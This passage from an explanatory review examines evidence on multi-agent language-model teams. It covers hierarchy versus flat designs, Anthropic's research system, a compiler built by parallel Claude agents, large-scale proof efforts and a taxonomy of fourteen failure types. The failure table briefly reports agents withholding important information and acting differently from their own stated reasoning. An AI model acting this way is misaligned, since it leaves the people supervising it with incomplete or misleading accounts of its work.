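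Agents that forwarded only facts did much better than agents that exchanged opinions, because opinions based on partial information spread to agents that had not seen the missing facts. Adding comments to the facts could mislead even an agent that had all of them. Comparing the team with separate agents is a weak test, since each separate agent lacks some of the facts. A single agent with every fact and the same budget as the team got 94.2% right, so pooling the facts roughly made up for splitting them, but it didn't make the team clearly better than that agent.

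The last three rows concern agents that could each read only one message but could transfer that right to another agent. Nobody assigned roles, yet in about a third of runs one agent collected enough reading rights to read every message and became a hub. Accuracy rose by 18 points. The agents used about two thirds of their tokens on coordination, mostly negotiating transfers and waiting for the hub. The designed hub was more accurate and used about half as many tokens. A short prompt in which the model described such a hub worked about as well.

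He and colleagues also capped each agent's reading so that no agent could see all the facts and agents had to pass them through relays. This setup comes close to a tree of nodes with small reading limits. On 56 of the decisions, a designed tree got 80.2% right and used the resources of 10.8 separate agents, while self-organised relays got 68.9% right and used the resources of 40.7. The self-organised relays resemble Leavitt's circle, where people had a workable network but never settled on a procedure. Of the six models tested, only the one used here often formed hubs, so the results are limited evidence about how other models organise themselves.

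Planning mattered even more when the answer was spread over a large collection of documents that no agent could read in full. Four agents that organised themselves kept opening the same documents and got 20% right. When three agents read different documents and a fourth combined their findings, the team got 93% right.

### Why studies disagree about hierarchy

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026), teams of 16 agents did better taking turns in a fixed order than working under a central coordinator. The coordinator assigned jobs to the other 15 agents, which then worked in parallel. In the fixed order, each agent read everything the earlier agents had produced, then chose its own role or decided not to contribute. On business tasks with several phases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.875 in sequence and 0.767 with a coordinator, on a scale from 0.25 to 1. Dochkina reports this as a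 14% advantage and found similar advantages with two other models. In an earlier test with eight agents and a weaker model, agents working in sequence scored 44% higher than agents that all chose their roles independently and at the same time.

The tasks were artificial, another model judged the answers, and Dochkina reports no result for one agent working alone. The sequence also gave later agents far more context than the coordinator's workers had, so its advantage isn't necessarily due to having no coordinator. It is slower, because 16 agents must work one after another instead of in two stages.

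A second study found in favour of hierarchy. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, organised agents into a planning layer, a layer that drafts and reviews answers, and a layer that checks the final output. In their flat team, agents with almost the same jobs discussed the question as equals. The table gives the scores for GPT-OSS-120B, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets:

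| Test | One agent | Flat team | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (linked facts) | 38.0 (2,687) | 48.4 (25,209) | 57.6 (12,046) |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 50.7 (1,328) | 69.0 (12,700) | 59.5 (5,994) |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 26.6 (425) | 31.1 (13,021) | 63.1 (3,318) |

Across three models, the hierarchy always used 46% to 79% fewer tokens than the flat team. It was also more accurate except on MuSR, where the flat team did better with two of the models. But the hierarchy used several times as many tokens as the single agent, which was never run with an equal token budget.

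Some of the hierarchy's advantage may also come from rules that a single agent could follow. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. The single agent never declined to answer these, while the hierarchy declined 14% to 40% of the time, depending on the model and settings. Clear instructions to say when a passage has no answer might have helped the single agent close part of the gap.

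Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested a wider range of structures on six kinds of task, using nine models and a matched limit on the total number of steps. Independent agents worked alone, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams had a coordinator who directed the others and checked their work. Members of decentralised teams all talked to each other, and hybrid teams combined both methods. The changes from the single agent's score on three of the tasks were:

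| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% | +73% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% | −1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% | −39% |

In financial analysis, agents could investigate regulations, news and company filings at the same time. The Minecraft tasks had little work that could be divided among agents. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third craft the wall. The messages between them took up steps that the single agent could use for the task.

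Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' records, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not ratios of failure rates. The teams typically failed 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. In financial analysis, centralised teams failed less often than the single agent, at 37% compared with 65%. The independent teams are a poor test of redundancy because their agents did not vote or compare answers.

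Checking adds overhead. Kim and colleagues put the overhead, relative to a single agent, at 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralised ones, 285% for centralised ones and 515% for hybrids. Hybrids coordinated the most but weren't the best structure for financial analysis or office tasks.

The studies disagree partly because they tested different kinds of hierarchy. Dochkina had a coordinator write one plan for workers who couldn't see each other's results. Wang and colleagues had managers choose a small team that could revise its drafts, and Kim and colleagues let a coordinator intervene between rounds. A hierarchy that reviews work is likely to do better than one that only assigns it, particularly if the first plan is poor.

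Stronger models seem better at organising themselves. When Dochkina let agents choose their roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than with fixed roles, and GLM-5 did worse. But stronger models also need a team less. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. This isn't a firm limit. Their decentralised teams gained a little on office tasks, and the model trained by Zarov and colleagues rose from 91.1% to 98.9% on one mathematics competition when it could hire eight specialists.

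Results also depend on what the team is compared with. In the comparisons that *PACE* (2026) examines, teams outscored a single quick answer 42% of the time, but outscored a vote among several answers only 25% of the time. The second comparison somewhat favors voting because it uses the best score that any version of the vote achieved. When given the same number of steps as a single agent on software and command-line tasks, two team designs scored an average of 4.2 points lower, though each comparison covered only 20 tasks. In another comparison with similar amounts of computation, two team methods beat voting by 1.3 and 2.7 points.

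### From shared workspaces to isolated nodes

Most of these teams had much more context than the nodes of a basic decomposition tree. The agents that Zarov and colleagues trained could each hold about 131,000 tokens, open any shared file and read another agent's full record. When such a team succeeds at professional work, it may have divided the task well, or its members may have repaired a bad division by looking up what they needed. An isolated node has only its question, so the team's success doesn't show that a tree of isolated nodes could do the same work.

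It is also hard to generalize from failures in one arrangement to the other. Teams that share everything can lose time reading messages or adopt a colleague's mistaken opinion, and isolated nodes avoid both problems. The advantage of forwarding bare facts suggests that restricting communication can sometimes help. But designers have to know what kind of message will be enough, and in that experiment it was obvious which facts each agent should pass on.

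Dochkina's comparison is the closest to a direct test of isolation, because the coordinator's workers had a plan but couldn't see each other's output. They scored about 11% to 12% below agents that worked in sequence. The two setups also differed in how agents chose their roles, so the effect of isolation alone could be larger or smaller. A cleaner test would keep the plan, model and budget the same and vary only how much of each other's work the agents could read.

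Sharing also makes a team harder to supervise. In a tree of self-contained subtasks, a person can judge a step by reading one question and one answer. An action in a shared workspace may depend on an earlier edit to a file or a message in another channel. The records preserve all of this, but a person needs much of the agents' context to check them.

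## Reports from large agent systems in use

Nobody can read the full records of hundreds of agents, so developers who run very large teams rely heavily on programs to check results. They have reported on teams of up to about 10,000 agents, far more than most controlled experiments have used.

### Research questions that spread out

In June 2025, Anthropic described the system behind the research feature of its chatbot Claude. According to a summary in The AI Engineer, *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, a lead agent plans the research, starts three to five helpers that search in parallel, and combines their findings. A separate step then handles the citations. Each helper has its own context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and condenses what it finds for the lead. Anthropic says that "the essence of search is compression", in a passage quoted on the programmer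 Simon Willison's weblog. The system is therefore a two-level tree in which helpers pass summaries up to the lead, which is closer to factored cognition than to a team with shared files.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that a system with Claude Opus 4 leading helpers that ran Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. If the test has a maximum score of 100, Opus 4 alone can't have scored more than 53. The system does best on questions with many independent parts, such as naming the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. Each helper can take different companies, and the lead agent only has to combine the lists.

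The system uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from extra computation, as it did when Zarov and colleagues gave a single agent as many tokens as a team. The checking of answers was also fairly weak. The news site The Decoder reports that a language model judged their accuracy and the quality of their sources.

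Anthropic warned in its account that such teams are less effective when the parts of a task depend closely on each other, as in coding, and ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* repeats the warning. The teams' advantage may also shrink as models improve. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, a single agent scored 83.7% on BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts, and a team scored 86.6%. The earlier gain was measured on an internal test, so the two gains aren't directly comparable.

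### Sixteen agents and the same bug

Eight months after that warning, an Anthropic researcher used a team of agents to code a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) reports that 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

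No agent was in charge. They worked on copies of one shared code repository, and each claimed a task by adding a small text file to it. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. Every session began with no memory of earlier ones, like a new player's turn in the programming relay, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on their progress. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read about 14 times as many tokens as they wrote.

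The work was easy to divide at first because the compiler had to pass hundreds of independent tests, and each agent could work on a different failing one. Compiling Linux, however, was a single large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 agents no longer helped.

Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by using GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files compiled by the agents' compiler. If it didn't, an agent could narrow down the fault by moving some of those files back to GCC and trying again.

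Suppose a kernel has 1,000 files and the new compiler gets ten of them wrong. An agent that tests a random 100 files has about a 65% chance of including at least one bad file. It can then isolate one in about seven more attempts by halving the number of suspect files each time. Other agents test different samples, so they mostly find different bugs.

Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. In this example, a sample would contain both files of a given pair only about 1% of the time, so these pairs are hard to find for the same reason as contradictions in the archive. Carlini had to add another search method to find them.

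He put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback, because agents solve the wrong problem unless the program that checks their work is "nearly perfect". Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks on every change. Agents also kept writing code that duplicated existing functions, and he assigned one agent to merge the duplicates.

The finished compiler passes 99% of most test suites, but the programs it produces are inefficient, and it still calls GCC for one step in starting Linux on x86 processors. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code, and Willison quotes him as saying it looks like "a competent textbook implementation".

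### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Carlini's solution depended on having a compiler that already worked. A team looking for a new mathematical result has no such reference. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The agents proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid that starts at rest and is subject to a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

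OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company divided its agents into groups and gave each a version of the whole problem. Some versions, if proved, would establish that the equations always behave well, and others that they can break down. Agents could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once.

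OpenAI's staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result.

This is more like giving the whole question to many teams and comparing their results, as defenders of HCH expect a sensible person at the top to do, than like splitting the question into self-contained subtasks. OpenAI doesn't explain how the 10,000 agents divided the work within their group, which would be more relevant to the theory of decomposition.

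The Navier–Stokes proof took about 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and 130 billion output tokens. The agents sent about one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they seem to have done a lot of work between messages, although one message may have had many readers. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. At that rate, the proof would cost $6.5 million.

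Once the agents had a proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

### Proofs and tests as interfaces

Lean also gives workers an unusually clear interface. One agent can write the exact statement of a lemma (an intermediate result that the main proof needs) and ask another to prove it. Lean's checker accepts the proof only if every step follows. The first agent can then use the lemma without reading its proof or trusting the agent that wrote it.

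A proof checker prevents many of the errors that would otherwise accumulate. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 lemmas and each attempt to prove one succeeds 20% of the time. The team can discard the attempts that the checker rejects, and will need about 5,000 attempts in total. Without a checker, even agents that got 99% of lemmas right would almost never produce a completely correct proof. The checker also rejects arguments that are persuasive but wrong, which removes one of John Wentworth's worries about trees.

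Anthropic has used this kind of checking with large teams. In September 2026, it published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had written using a system called Prove2Me. Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced a formal proof with general tools and a shared database. Mathematicians had known a proof of the theorem since the 1990s, so the agents didn't have to discover its main ideas.

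Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) describes a team of a hundred agents that formed two tiers when working on formal proofs but stayed flat on another task. Work may be easier to delegate when it can be stated exactly, as in formal proofs, but two tasks are too few to establish this.

Well-defined requests also seem to help outside mathematics. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, sending a clear request and getting back a clear result, but do worse when they have to interact as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

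Wentworth's view that good interfaces are scarce still applies to the choice of lemmas. If a lemma is false, every attempt to prove it will fail, and a true lemma may be no use to the main proof. A checker also can't verify that a formal statement matches the question the person meant to ask.

Tests are also limited to the cases someone thought to include. The compiler Carlini's agents built could pass nearly every test and still fail on some real projects. There may be no automatic test of whether a research report's conclusion is right, so whoever receives the report has to trust it, check it or repeat the work.

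### Fourteen kinds of failure

The most systematic evidence about failures comes from smaller teams of agents. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,642 runs by seven systems that did coding, mathematics and general tasks. These systems failed between 41% and 87% of the time.

Six experts first examined 150 records, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and used them to identify types of failure. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. In a test against the experts' labels, o1 was right 94% of the time, but it missed 23% of the failures they had found. The 14 types, as shares of all the failures recorded, were:

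| Category | Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| System design | Not recognising that the task is complete | 12.4% |
| System design | Not following the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| System design | Losing earlier context | 2.8% |
| System design | Not keeping to an assigned role | 1.5% |
| Coordination | Acting differently from one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
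| Coordination | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Coordination | Making assumptions instead of asking | 6.8% |
| Coordination | Restarting a conversation unexpectedly | 2.2% |
| Coordination | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Coordination | Withholding important information | 0.9% |
| Verification | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| Verification | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
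| Verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

Design failures make up about 44% of the total, coordination failures 32% and verification failures 24%. But a single agent can also repeat steps, ignore requirements or act differently from its own reasoning. The two types that most clearly require a second agent, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, account for less than 3%. Without records of single agents doing the same tasks, we can't tell how many of the other failures came from working in a team.

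Splitting context between agents can make a task fail. In one case, an agent that handled a phone app had the required username format but didn't pass it to its supervisor. The supervisor didn't request it, and kept trying to log in with the wrong format until the task failed.

Checks were often superficial. One system wrote a chess program that compiled and passed review but didn't follow the rules of chess. Adding a step that checked the program against the task's overall aim improved the system's success rate by 15.6%, with the same underlying model. Cemri and colleagues argue from such results that better models alone won't solve these problems, because even capable people fail in badly designed organisations.

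The models in the study are now old. They include GPT-4, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, and the newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in early 2025. Carlini's experience suggests that better models also matter a great deal. When he gave the compiler project to successive versions of Claude, early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 could produce one that passed large test suites, but only Opus 4.6 could produce one that compiled large projects such as Linux.

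The systems in the study also differ from a tree of isolated nodes because, according to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), their agents shared a workspace and a central coordinator. Three of the failure types (repeating steps, losing earlier context and restarting a conversation) depend on a shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Together they make up about 21% of the recorded failures. But agents with separate contexts can duplicate each other's work, as when Carlini's agents all fixed the same bug.

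### Chosen cases and missing comparisons

Developers choose which projects to publish. OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem, and its announcement is about the one they solved. More than half of the tokens went to other problems, including the successful work on fluids without viscosity. Carlini's report is more informative about failure because he chose a project at the limit of the model's abilities and listed what the model was unable to do.

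Few reports compare the team with a single agent. Carlini ran 16 agents for two weeks but didn't try the same work with one, which would have needed about 32 weeks if the 16 did no unnecessary work. For the largest teams, such a test is impossible, because an agent writing 50 tokens a second would need about 82 years to produce the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI could instead have compared its group with 10,000 agents working separately, to show how much the agents' messages to each other contributed, but it reports no such comparison.

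*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes how the coding company Cursor had two agent teams, one with an older design and one with a newer design, each build SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. The better-coordinated team achieved similar quality at a fraction of the cost. This is evidence that coordination affects cost, but it doesn't show that either team was better than one agent.

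In an outside test, *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), Vals AI compared GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 working alone and in teams on software projects, with each model at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the difference in scores was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort. Vals AI suggests considering paying for more reasoning by a single agent as an alternative.

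Most of these agents also had access to far more information than factored cognition allows. Judges in Ought's experiments saw only short extracts from a review, while Carlini's agents had the whole repository and OpenAI's had a stored copy of the internet. The helpers in Anthropic's research system were more like isolated nodes because each had its own context and returned only condensed findings. But they could search for missing information, so their success may depend on recovering context that the lead agent left out of its request.
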